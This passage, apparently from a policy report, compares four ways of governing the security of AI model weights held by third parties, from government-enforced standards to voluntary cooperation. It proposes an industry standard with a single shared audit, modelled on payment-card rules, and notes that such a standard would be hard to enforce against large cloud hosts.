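Mitch and colleagues also recommend proportionality, matching the requirements to a company's risk and its capacity to meet them. They compare four ways of governing AI security. Government-enforced standards would achieve the most security but burden the industry most. A scheme that authorises developers for federal use would be in the middle, much like the cloud security programme they partly model it on. Industry-led certification would be easier on companies but probably have weaker standards, and voluntary cooperation would improve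 security only in some areas. These ratings are judgements, and Mitch and colleagues caution that features of the older systems may reflect political compromises rather than good design.

The rules for payment cards are the most useful model for private buyers, because an industry body writes them and card companies enforce them largely through contracts. A shop that ignores the rules can be fined or barred from taking cards. AI developers could agree on one standard for everyone who holds their weights and accept the same independent audit. A host would then need one thorough audit instead of a different one for each developer. This would work well for evaluators and on-premises customers, which need the developers' permission to get a copy of the weights. It would be harder to enforce against the largest cloud hosts, because a developer that withdrew its weights from one might have nowhere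 else to run its model.
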